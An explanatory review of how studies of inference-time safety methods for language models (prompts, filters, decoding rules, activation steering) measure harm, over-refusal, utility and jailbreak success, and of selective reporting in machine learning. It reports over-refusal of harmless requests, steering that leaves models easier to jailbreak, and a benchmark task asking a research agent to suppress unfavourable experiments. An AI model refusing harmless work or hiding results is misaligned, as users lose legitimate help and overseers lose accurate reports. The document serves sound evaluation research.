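# Core outcome sets for comparing inference-time safety interventions on language models

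## Inference-time safety interventions and the idea of a core outcome set

An inference-time safety intervention is a change developers make to a running large language model to reduce harmful output. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines inference as the process by which an AI generates outputs from a given input. Such an intervention can add instructions to the input, screen the output, alter how the model picks its next word, or shift its internal state.

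In medicine, a core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every clinical trial in a given area should measure and report. Researchers who test inference-time interventions appear to have no such list. Some papers count harmful answers and others count harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, so readers often cannot tell which method works better. Medical researchers had the same problem with clinical trials and responded with core outcome sets and public registration of each trial's outcomes before the trial begins.

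### How the interventions work

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually make a model safer by training it further, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights using people's preferences between answers. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that such fine-tuning is costly, can reduce general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. An inference-time intervention leaves the answering model's weights unchanged.

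Most developers use both safety training and inference-time interventions. Training teaches safe behaviour from a finite set of examples, but the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited, so a safety-trained model still gives harmful answers to some prompts, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. The AI company xAI lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters as separate safeguards in a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

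The simplest intervention is a safety prompt. In a version called self-reminder, the system wraps the user's request in instructions to behave responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) explains that the method relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions.

Input and output filters put a classifier between the user and the model. The classifier scores the request, the reply or both, and the system blocks the exchange when the score passes a threshold. The classifier may itself be a fine-tuned language model, but the filter does not change the model that answers the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that reads each reply in the context of the request, checking it in batches as the model writes. To save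 compute, a first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, and decoding-time methods change those probabilities before the system picks a token. Einbinder and colleagues describe a common rule that multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here V is the estimated chance that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues with that token. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with V equal to 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, setting λ to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.27 and 0.73. Einbinder and colleagues instead propose a cutoff that gives any token whose V falls below a threshold a probability of zero and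 keeps the relative odds of the others.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In the notation of *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), the intervention replaces an activation h with h + αw, where w is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the change. One way to find w is to average the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Steering can make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

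In prompted self-checking, the model reviews its own output. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations that involve images, includes a defence called self-examination, in which the system shows the model its draft and asks whether the text is harmful. If the model answers yes, the system withholds the draft and sends a stock refusal.

These families overlap, and *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of them. It delays showing the user the most recent tokens while a separate guard model checks them. If the guard model flags a problem, the system deletes those tokens, prompts the language model to criticise what it wrote, and lets it continue from that criticism. Saglam and Kalogerias instead adjust the numerical representation of the prompt until a moderation service gives the reply a low harm score. A useful list of outcomes would have to suit all of these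 designs, because a developer may be choosing between a prompt, a filter and a steering vector.

### Outcomes and instruments

An outcome is what a study measures, such as harmful answers or wrongly refused requests. An instrument is the dataset, judge and scoring rule that the study uses to measure it. The judge is the model, rule or person that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, helpful or a refusal.

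Medical researchers make the same distinction between what to measure and how to measure it. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of anxiety, which is the outcome, and the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, which is one instrument for measuring it. Trials can differ in either. The handbook cites a review of cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice, and a survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials that used 2,194 different scales.

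Naming the measurement instrument does not fully define an outcome. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial that registers its outcome as the PHQ-9, a patient health questionnaire, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12. Up to 27 different results could fit that description, since the investigators have not said, for instance, whether they will report the score itself, the change since the start, or the share of patients past some cutoff. Under the guidance, a complete definition has six elements: the outcome domain, the specific measurement, the metric taken from each participant, any cutoff, whether the value is continuous or categorical, and the time point. Most of these have rough counterparts in language-model experiments. For example, researchers must pick a cutoff before they can convert harm scores from 0 to 1 into a count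 of harmful answers.

Studies usually have several outcomes, and the main claim rests on the primary outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, defines the primary outcome as the prespecified outcome most important to the people concerned, including patients, clinicians and policymakers. Investigators also use it to work out how many participants they need. Prespecifying it matters because an author who chooses the primary outcome after seeing the results can choose whichever looks most flattering.

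### The three basic rates

Three rates recur in the literature on inference-time safety. Each is a simple proportion, and the counts below are invented.

| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate | harmful answers to plainly harmful requests ÷ all plainly harmful requests | 12 of 200 = 6% |
| Attack success rate | harmful answers to requests built to get past the safeguards ÷ all such requests | 50 of 200 = 25% |
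| Over-refusal rate | refusals of harmless requests ÷ all harmless requests | 20 of 250 = 8% |

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a common example of over-refusal. A user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program, and a cautious model refuses because of the word "kill".

An attack success rate is easy to calculate, but choosing the judge and the denominator is difficult. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true criterion for an undesirable reply, which researchers can rarely apply directly, from the judge that stands in for it. An attack success rate is therefore an estimate, and two such rates are worth comparing only if they are valid estimates of comparable things.

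Two papers report over-refusal under the same name and with nearly the same formula, but they identify refusals differently. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each reply with a list of standard refusals and counts a refusal when the similarity passes a threshold, regardless of what follows. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. A reply that apologises and then helps could count as a refusal under the first method and an answer under the second. The reverse could happen with a polite evasion that contains no stock phrase.

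Denominators also vary. Hu and colleagues define the harmful response rate over all the responses a model generates, so the rate depends on what share of the requests were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues report that their filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's production traffic. That figure measures the burden on ordinary users and is not comparable to an over-refusal rate from a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where even a good model may refuse several percent.

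The remaining two kinds of outcome are utility and robustness. Utility is how well the model still does its ordinary work with the intervention in place, and robustness is how much of a safety gain remains when conditions change or an attacker adapts. The attack success rate measures part of robustness, but none of the three rates fully measures utility, because a model that answers every harmless question can still answer badly. Hu and colleagues saw this in a pilot test of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main one. At full strength, the method cut the harmful response rate from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score on responses that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

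### Two papers that no reader can rank

Suppose two papers study the same language model. The first tests a safety prompt on 200 harmful requests and reports only how many answers were harmful. The second tests activation steering on 300 harmless requests and a general-knowledge exam.

| Outcome | Safety prompt | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate | 5% (10 of 200) | not reported |
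| Over-refusal rate | not reported | 3% (9 of 300) |
| Exam score | not reported | 70%, against 71% without steering |

Both sets of results look good, but no row of the table has two numbers in it, so the published figures don't show which intervention is better. The safety prompt might make the model refuse 30% of harmless requests, in which case most developers would avoid it. Or it might make the model refuse only 3% while the steering method leaves harmful answers as common as before, in which case the prompt is clearly better.

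Worthless methods could also produce these results. A model that refuses everything has a harmful response rate of zero, so it would beat the safety prompt on the only outcome measured in that study. A steering vector of zero changes nothing, so it would preserve the exam score perfectly. Studies need to report harm, over-refusal and utility together because each is easy to improve if the others are allowed to get worse.

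An intervention can make a model refuse more safe requests as well as more unsafe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a safety prompt on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs 250 safe requests that look unsafe with 200 unsafe ones in similar wording. With the prompt, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5% (39 more requests), and refusals of safe requests rose from 13.2% to 24.0% (27 more). Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. Reporting only the results for unsafe requests would have hidden the increase in refusals of safe ones.

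Even with the blanks filled in, the two imagined papers' results would be hard to compare if each paper kept its own datasets and judges. A 5% harmful response rate on hard requests may be a better result than 2% on easy ones. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody would accept a medical trial, however large, that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They argue that studies of attacks on language models often make this kind of comparison.

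### What a core outcome set would supply

The best-known definition of a core outcome set comes from the COMET (Core Outcome Measures in Effectiveness Trials) Initiative, which promotes these sets and keeps a database of them. Its *About COMET* page defines a core outcome set as an agreed, standardised set of outcomes that all clinical trials of a specific condition should measure and report as a minimum. These sets are meant to make results easier to compare and combine.

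A core outcome set is the minimum a study should report. COMET states that studies are not restricted to the outcomes in the set, and it expects researchers to keep exploring others. If the set contained all three outcomes in the table, both teams in the imagined papers would have to fill every row. The steering team could still add another test, such as whether the model's writing style had changed. If either team left out over-refusal because the number was embarrassing, readers would notice the gap.

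COMET uses the term for a set of outcomes to measure and leaves the choice of how to measure them to a later step. *How to select outcome measurement instruments* (Prinsen, Vohra and colleagues, 2016) gives a guideline for that step, because results are still hard to combine when studies measure the same outcome with many different instruments. *Core Outcome Set*, from OMERACT, a group that standardises outcomes in rheumatology, counts the instruments as part of the set. The difference matters for language models because datasets and judges go out of date quickly. A list of outcomes could outlast several generations of benchmarks, but with only that list, the two imagined papers would both report every outcome and measure them with different tests.

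Registration adds a public, dated record of which outcomes a study will measure and how. Investigators file it before they know the results. Ying and colleagues explain that readers can then check whether the investigators left out a planned outcome or changed its definition.

The evidence needs to show whether an agreed minimum set of outcomes, supported by registration, would make studies of inference-time safety interventions comparable enough to rank or pool. It also needs to show which measures of harm, utility and robustness the set should include.

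## What studies of inference-time safety methods report and leave out

Real papers on inference-time safety have gaps much like those of the two imagined papers. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve activation steering methods and benchmarks and recorded which side effects each work had checked for. Most of the works checked fluency or exam scores, but none tested whether the model's other safety behaviour held up under attack.

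### Side effects of steering

Goyal and Daumé separate efficacy, whether steering changes the behaviour it targets, from specificity, whether it leaves other behaviour unchanged. They divide specificity into three kinds. A method has general specificity if the model still writes fluently and performs well on unrelated tasks, control specificity if behaviour closely related to the target stays the same, and robust specificity if that related behaviour also stays the same when conditions change, such as during an attack.

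When steering aims to reduce over-refusal, for example, the target behaviour is answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. To check general specificity, Goyal and Daumé measure the fluency of the model's text and the model's scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For control specificity, they check whether the model still refuses plainly harmful requests. For robust specificity, they send it harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak (text meant to get past the safeguards). Each result is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's, so a large negative number means steering did damage.

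The scheme also fits targets unrelated to refusal. If the aim is to make a model follow a supplied document that contradicts what it learned in training, the control property is answering correctly without a document, and the robustness test uses an irrelevant document.

| Kind of specificity | Works that checked it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| General | 8 (5 checked fluency or coherence, 3 checked benchmark scores) |
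| Control | 1, and 1 more in part |
| Robust | 0 |

Three of the twelve works checked none of these. The only work with a full control check presented a method for reducing over-refusal while keeping refusals of harmful requests, and it did not check general abilities. The only partial check was in a paper that tested whether making a model refuse harmful requests also changed its answers to harmless ones.

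The zero for robust specificity partly reflects which works are in the review. Some are not about safety, such as AxBench, which scores how well a method can push a model towards mentioning a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. A jailbreak test would not be expected there. Some papers also tried their methods on new kinds of data, but only to see whether the intended effect carried over, which Goyal and Daumé do not count as testing robust specificity. The missing check is still serious for safety methods, because in Goyal and Daumé's own experiments, steering that left ordinary refusals largely intact made models easier to jailbreak.

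### Five recent methods

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture of what studies of methods other than steering report. This is not a systematic review, and five papers are far too few to estimate how common any reporting gap is. Three are hand-picked papers on methods that act while the model writes. The other two came from a search whose terms included over-refusal and latency (the delay a user experiences), so they are more likely than most to report those outcomes. None of the five proposes a safety prompt.

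Of the three hand-picked papers, one describes the value filter of Einbinder and colleagues and another the CARE system of Hu and colleagues. The third, *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a defence for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The system detects when the model stops restating the problem and starts exploring solutions, and at that point inserts a reminder to be responsible and to consider whether to answer at all. It then samples ten continuations and keeps the one whose attention scores are most strongly tied to the reminder.

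The search added *TERM* (2026), which presents a defence that alters the model's internal state, and *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents one that needs no access to the model's internals. In the table, "no" means the outcome is absent from the paper's stated metrics and main results. A dash means only that the table has no entry, so the paper may still report the outcome.

| Paper | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | General ability | Adapting opponent | Running cost |
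|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReasoningGuard* | AdvBench, judged by GPT-4o; Sorry-Bench, judged by a fine-tuned Mistral-7B | XSTest | MMLU, GPQA, MATH500 | no | time per token, 1.05 and 1.09 times normal |
| Einbinder and colleagues | HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | no; false-intervention rate instead | no exam; helpfulness, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | no | comparable to rival methods |
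| Hu and colleagues | BeaverTails, judged by a HarmBench classifier | no | no exam; answer quality, judged by GPT-4o | no | average wait, in tokens |
| *TERM* | defence success rate under jailbreaks | over-refusal rate on three models | – | – | – |
| *DoubtProbe* | attack success rate | false positive rate on harmless requests | – | – | end-to-end latency |

All five papers measure harm in some form. Of the three hand-picked papers, only *ReasoningGuard* also reports an over-refusal test and exam scores. *ReasoningGuard* also tests four existing attacks but describes none as adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows about the inserted reminder might do better than those attacks did.

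Even when two papers cover the same outcome, their numbers are rarely comparable. BeaverTails, a benchmark for the safety and quality of answers, appears in two rows. The starting rate of 12.28% in Hu and colleagues' pilot test is close to the 14% that Einbinder and colleagues report without their filter, but the similarity means little because the two teams used different judges and models.

Studies also differ in their cutoff for harm. In *ReasoningGuard*, GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and only answers that score 5 count toward the harmfulness rate. An answer that scores 4 is therefore counted the same as a refusal, though a judge that gives only a yes or no might well call that answer harmful.

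Einbinder and colleagues report a false-intervention rate instead of over-refusal. This is the share of safe answers, meaning those that would have been safe without the filter, in which it still blocked a token. They prove an upper limit on this rate. If the filter blocks tokens whose estimated safety falls below c, and p is the chance that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely, the limit is c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − p)/p over prompts whose answers turn out safe. With c at 0.1 and p at 0.9 for every prompt, the filter would block a token in at most about 1.2% of safe answers. The proof assumes exact safety values, so the team calibrates the cutoff on held-out safe answers.

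The false-intervention rate can't substitute for an over-refusal rate. Einbinder and colleagues try target levels from 5% to 85%, and a model that refused 85% of harmless requests would be useless. An intervention may replace one harmless wording with another or turn a good answer into an evasive one, and both count equally toward the rate. The team's helpfulness scores should reflect some of that damage, but they don't show how often the model refused.

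*ReasoningGuard* uses XSTest, the benchmark of safe and unsafe requests in similar wording. The paper summarizes its results partly with an F1 score that combines compliance with safe requests and refusal of unsafe ones, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model refuses too much or too little. The paper also reports separate shares for full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, which readers would need to compare its results with those of *TERM* or *DoubtProbe*.

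Studies report overhead in at least three units. *ReasoningGuard* compares the average time to produce one token with and without the defence. This ratio would stay the same if the defence made every answer twice as long. Hu and colleagues count the tokens a user waits for, with 40 at the start and another 40 each time the system rewrites a passage. Their method averages about 57 tokens, or roughly 0.43 rewrites per answer. The token count leaves out the computation needed to run the guard model. *DoubtProbe* uses end-to-end latency, which covers everything the user waits for but also depends on the hardware. The published averages don't give enough information to convert any of these measures into another.

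The word "robustness" has more than one meaning. Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to their filter's safety estimates, and their method produced more harmless answers than a competing method in 14 of 15 settings. This helps show how the filter performs when its estimates are imperfect, but not how it performs against an attacker who searches for inputs it misjudges, because those errors would not be random.

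### What larger surveys find

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found similar gaps when they compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaking in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research). They write that 20 of the 28 judge attacks by success rate alone, though their comparison table shows 18. In the same table, 14 works cover how well defences succeed. Only five of those also cover whether the defence preserves the model's usefulness, and three cover success, usefulness and running cost. None of the 28 measures whether an attack's success is stable across repeated runs.

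Most of these works set out how others should test, and many concern attacks more than defences. Omitting a utility measure is a smaller fault in a benchmark of attacks than in a paper that recommends a filter. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, examined guardrails, meaning filters and monitors placed around a model. They conclude that evaluations concentrate on blocking known attacks and often overlook both running cost and the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake. They don't count how many evaluations do this, so their claim is weaker evidence than a tally would be.

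*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that an overall over-refusal rate can hide inconsistency. A model might refuse 10% of harmless requests because it always refuses one topic in ten, or because it refuses one wording in ten on every topic. In the second case, users could usually get an answer by rephrasing. The paper argues that evaluations of jailbreak defences do not test whether a defence makes the model respond less consistently to rewordings of the same harmless request.

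### What counts as a successful attack

Papers report attack success more often than any other outcome, but they define it differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions. A reply may count as a success if it breaks a policy, is not a refusal, gives useful help, or completes the attacker's task.

The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three openly available models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. One judge counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. One type of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under this judge. A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing the help was, counted only 4 successes (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last under the second.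 When the team read one model's 50 selected replies to this attack, they found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping the attacker. The replies had no independent labels, so the experiment doesn't establish that 2.7% is the right figure.

Papers also differ in how they calculate an attack's success rate from repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures: the share of all attempts that work, the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, and the share of requests for which at least one variant of the attack works. Suppose a team tries 100 harmful requests five times each, and 40 of them get a harmful answer exactly once. The first measure is 40 out of 500, or 8%, and the second is 40 out of 100, or 40%. If a second variant of the attack works on 20 more requests, the third measure is 60%.

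More attempts raise the any-attempt figure even if the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for independent attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The 60% figure matters more to a developer worried about persistent attackers, but results from a paper that allows one attempt can't be compared with results from a paper that allows 90.

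Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates that help to sort these disagreements: the rates must estimate comparable things, and the estimates must be valid. Rates for one attempt and for 90 attempts fail the first condition, however good the judge. A judge that counts a mere restatement of the request as help fails the second, which a better judge would correct. The team also finds that the meaning of attack success varies within and between studies.

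Wang, Ji and colleagues separate the attack success rate from the pass guardrail rate, the share of attacks that a filter lets through. An attack that passes an input filter can still fail because the model refuses. A filter might therefore miss 30% of attacks while the whole system gives harmful answers to only 5%, and a paper could present either number as the filter's result.

Interpreting an attack success rate also requires a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs each attack success rate with the rate of unsafe answers to the same requests without an attack, because some models answer harmful requests anyway. Xu and colleagues build a baseline into their defence success rate, which is the relative fall in attack success. A defence that cuts attack success from 12% to 10% scores 17% on this measure. A reader who took "defence success rate" to mean the share of attacks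 that fail would be misled, because that share is 90%.

Other surveys reach compatible conclusions. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) sorts methods for judging jailbreaks into five types and finds limitations in each. Human experts, for instance, are accurate but too expensive for large tests. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) states that an attack success rate "is not an intrinsic property of a specific method". A defence's score likewise depends on the particular combination of model, attack, judge and counting rule.

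### Why an outcome may be missing

Comparing papers can reveal missing outcomes and mismatched instruments, but not why an outcome is missing. If a paper doesn't report over-refusal, the team may never have measured it, or may have measured it and left it out because they ran out of space or the result was bad.

Someone who checked only the main results tables would wrongly mark some outcomes as missing. *ReasoningGuard* reports its main over-refusal results in an appendix, and Einbinder and colleagues do the same with their running costs.

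A change of measure within a paper is just as hard to interpret. *ReasoningGuard* reports the share of AdvBench answers with the top harm score of 5 for its main comparison, but the average score for three further models. Over 50 answers, an average of 1.08 could come from one answer that scored 5 or from four that scored 2, so the share with the top score could be 2% or zero. There is a good reason to prefer the average here, because the final answers of those models averaged between 1.00 and 1.30 even without a defence, and a count of top scores would have left little to compare. The paper labels the measure clearly, but readers can't tell from the paper alone whether the team chose the average before or after seeing the results. They would need a dated plan or a record of every analysis the team ran.

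## Selective reporting across machine learning

A team that measures many outcomes and publishes only some of them can report a gain that is due entirely to chance, without falsifying anything. Simple probability shows how large this risk is, and experiments in several areas of machine learning have measured how much a convenient choice of dataset, comparison method or random seed can improve a result. It is harder to establish that authors look at the results before deciding what to publish. Outsiders have seen this selection directly in a few cases, but more often they infer it from patterns across many papers. Audits have also found that most published results lack basic documentation, but that alone is not evidence of selection.

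### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose a method has no effect, and its developers test it on m independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain by luck. The chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95^m, which is about 40% for ten metrics and 64% for twenty.

The 5% figure assumes that the developers run a significance test. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) observe in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that much of the machine learning literature reports only raw scores and calls a method better if it has more of the best scores, marked in bold. Without a test, a method with no effect has about an even chance of beating its rival on any one metric.

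| Independent metrics tried | Chance of at least one false gain, 5% test | Chance of at least one false gain, raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% |

Real metrics overlap, which lowers these figures. Ten copies of the same metric give only one chance of a false gain, so the risk stays at 5%. For ten normally distributed test statistics with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the risk is about 25%.

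Reducing harmful answers often increases over-refusal, and vice versa, so developers can make a safety method look good by not reporting one of them, even without a lucky result.

The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI research agents, includes a task in which a supervisor tells the agent to report one significant experiment (p = 0.031) and suppress eleven others. With twelve tests, the corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. Even if none of the twelve experiments had a real effect, the smallest p-value would be 0.031 or lower about 31% of the time. Readers can apply the correction only if they know about all twelve experiments.

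### Datasets, seeds and baselines

A team with three metrics, four datasets and five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) can produce 60 results for one method. If the results were independent and each were tested at the 5% level, a useless method would show at least one significant gain about 95% of the time. The results are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. An agreed list of outcomes would limit the choice of metrics but not the choice of datasets or seeds.

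Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, proved that the same formula applies when an author picks one dataset out of many, and that requiring results on more datasets need not help. Suppose a useless method's gains across 100 datasets follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the author publishes the best 50. Those 50 gains will average about 0.8, above the 0.23 threshold for significance in a standard one-sided test on 50 results.

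Komiyama and Maehara propose an "inspector" who tries the method on fresh datasets and compares the new average with the reported one. If 50 fresh datasets gave an average near 0 in this example, the gap of 0.8 would be about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. They tested the idea on 66 real datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression, a simpler method, on most of these. Selecting datasets let Komiyama and Maehara claim the opposite, but the inspector detected the selection.

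An absurd method can also appear to work if its inventor chooses the datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a method for comparing time series that discards the first quarter of each one. It beats the ordinary method on all twenty datasets shown, which were selected because it happened to win on them. The advantage disappears on the full archive.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much serious methods could gain from a favorable choice of datasets. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets and ranked the methods on different subsets of the data. Six of the methods (46%) ranked first on at least one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets, and ten (77%) ranked in the top three on at least one. With sets of three datasets, those counts rose to seven and twelve.

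Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets, so researchers have plenty of opportunity to select favorable ones. Roque and colleagues did not test whether anyone had done so, and they use "cherry-picking" for random choices as well as deliberate ones. They also found that going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. This finding is compatible with Komiyama and Maehara's result because Roque and colleagues drew from a fixed pool of thirteen datasets, and choosing six from thirteen leaves an author much less freedom than choosing six from a hundred.

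*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports controlled comparisons on 2,047 tabular datasets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Choosing the best of ten random seeds raised the average AUC by 0.045. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The score rose on 92% of the datasets, but the effect disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows. Roth also found that changing the metric changed the ranking of the models on 31% of the datasets. It is not yet known whether effects of this size occur with text.

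Many safety tests are small enough for this kind of noise to matter. Suppose each of 200 harmful requests has a 10% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time a team runs the test. The measured rate will vary between runs, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A team that ran the test ten times and published the lowest figure would report about 7%, on average, instead of 10%.

A new method looks better when its baseline, the existing method it is compared with, is weak. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat standard numerical methods, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared the speed of a rough machine learning solution with that of a very precise standard one, although standard solvers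 also run faster at lower precision. Others used a slow standard method as the baseline when a much faster one existed.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One claimed speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Another method, reported to be 24 times faster than the standard one, was ten times slower.

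Similar problems occur in research on language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate seven reinforcement learning papers that each claimed to have improved a model's reasoning. They found no improvement, because the papers had scored the untreated models much lower than earlier reports had.

### Selection that outsiders have seen

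The best-documented case of selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model there and published a score only for the version they preferred. Its sample of votes from January to March 2025 included 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

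Publishing only the best of several scores overstates the model's performance. Every score contains random error, and the highest score tends to reflect favorable error as well as a good model. The overstatement occurs even if all the models are identical.

To check this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is right, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If a developer tested 27 identical models with 95% margins of that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

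The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation's result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive.

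New votes should correct a score that was high by luck, but they would not remove an advantage that comes from picking a variant voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it useful for developers to find their best model this way. That defence works only if the developer then releases the same model, and the programmer Simon Willison points out that Meta did not release the Llama 4 model that did so well on the leaderboard.

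Singh and colleagues could see that the private models existed, but not their final scores. Their work is therefore direct evidence that developers left results unpublished, but it does not show how much any developer gained. The paper discloses that some of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena maintains that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule that makes every score permanently public, including those of private variants.

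Selective reporting is sometimes visible within a single paper. McGreivy and Hakim found three papers that compared their method with a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the main text. Other papers gave running times for some equations but not others.

### Selection inferred from patterns

Most of the other evidence comes from patterns across many papers. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of papers on machine learning for partial differential equations and found 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. They consider this share of good results unusually high compared with other sciences.

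They also compared two groups of papers. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 61 (80%) mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract. The second group was a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers for these problems. Only 5 of these papers (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 (12%) mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors advertise good speed results and seldom report bad ones.

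This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 76 papers come from a review that included only papers comparing speed or computing requirements with a standard method, while the 60 papers did not have to meet that condition. Among papers that reported speed, the share that put it in the abstract was similar (61 of 76 and 5 of 7). The more convincing finding is that 53 of the 60 papers did not mention a well-known disadvantage of their method. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof.

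*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) examines why studies that apply machine learning to scientific questions tend to report lower accuracy when they have more data, although more data should not make a properly trained model worse. Publication bias could explain this. Small studies give noisier estimates, so if journals mostly publish the high ones, published small studies will overstate accuracy. Overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small or overused dataset, could also explain it.

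*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows mathematically that simple forms of selective reporting can produce the same distribution of published test statistics as honest reporting of larger effects. A set of papers with no suspicious pattern may therefore still exaggerate its results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* notes that, for a single paper, an outsider can hardly ever tell whether the authors chose their datasets before or after seeing the results.

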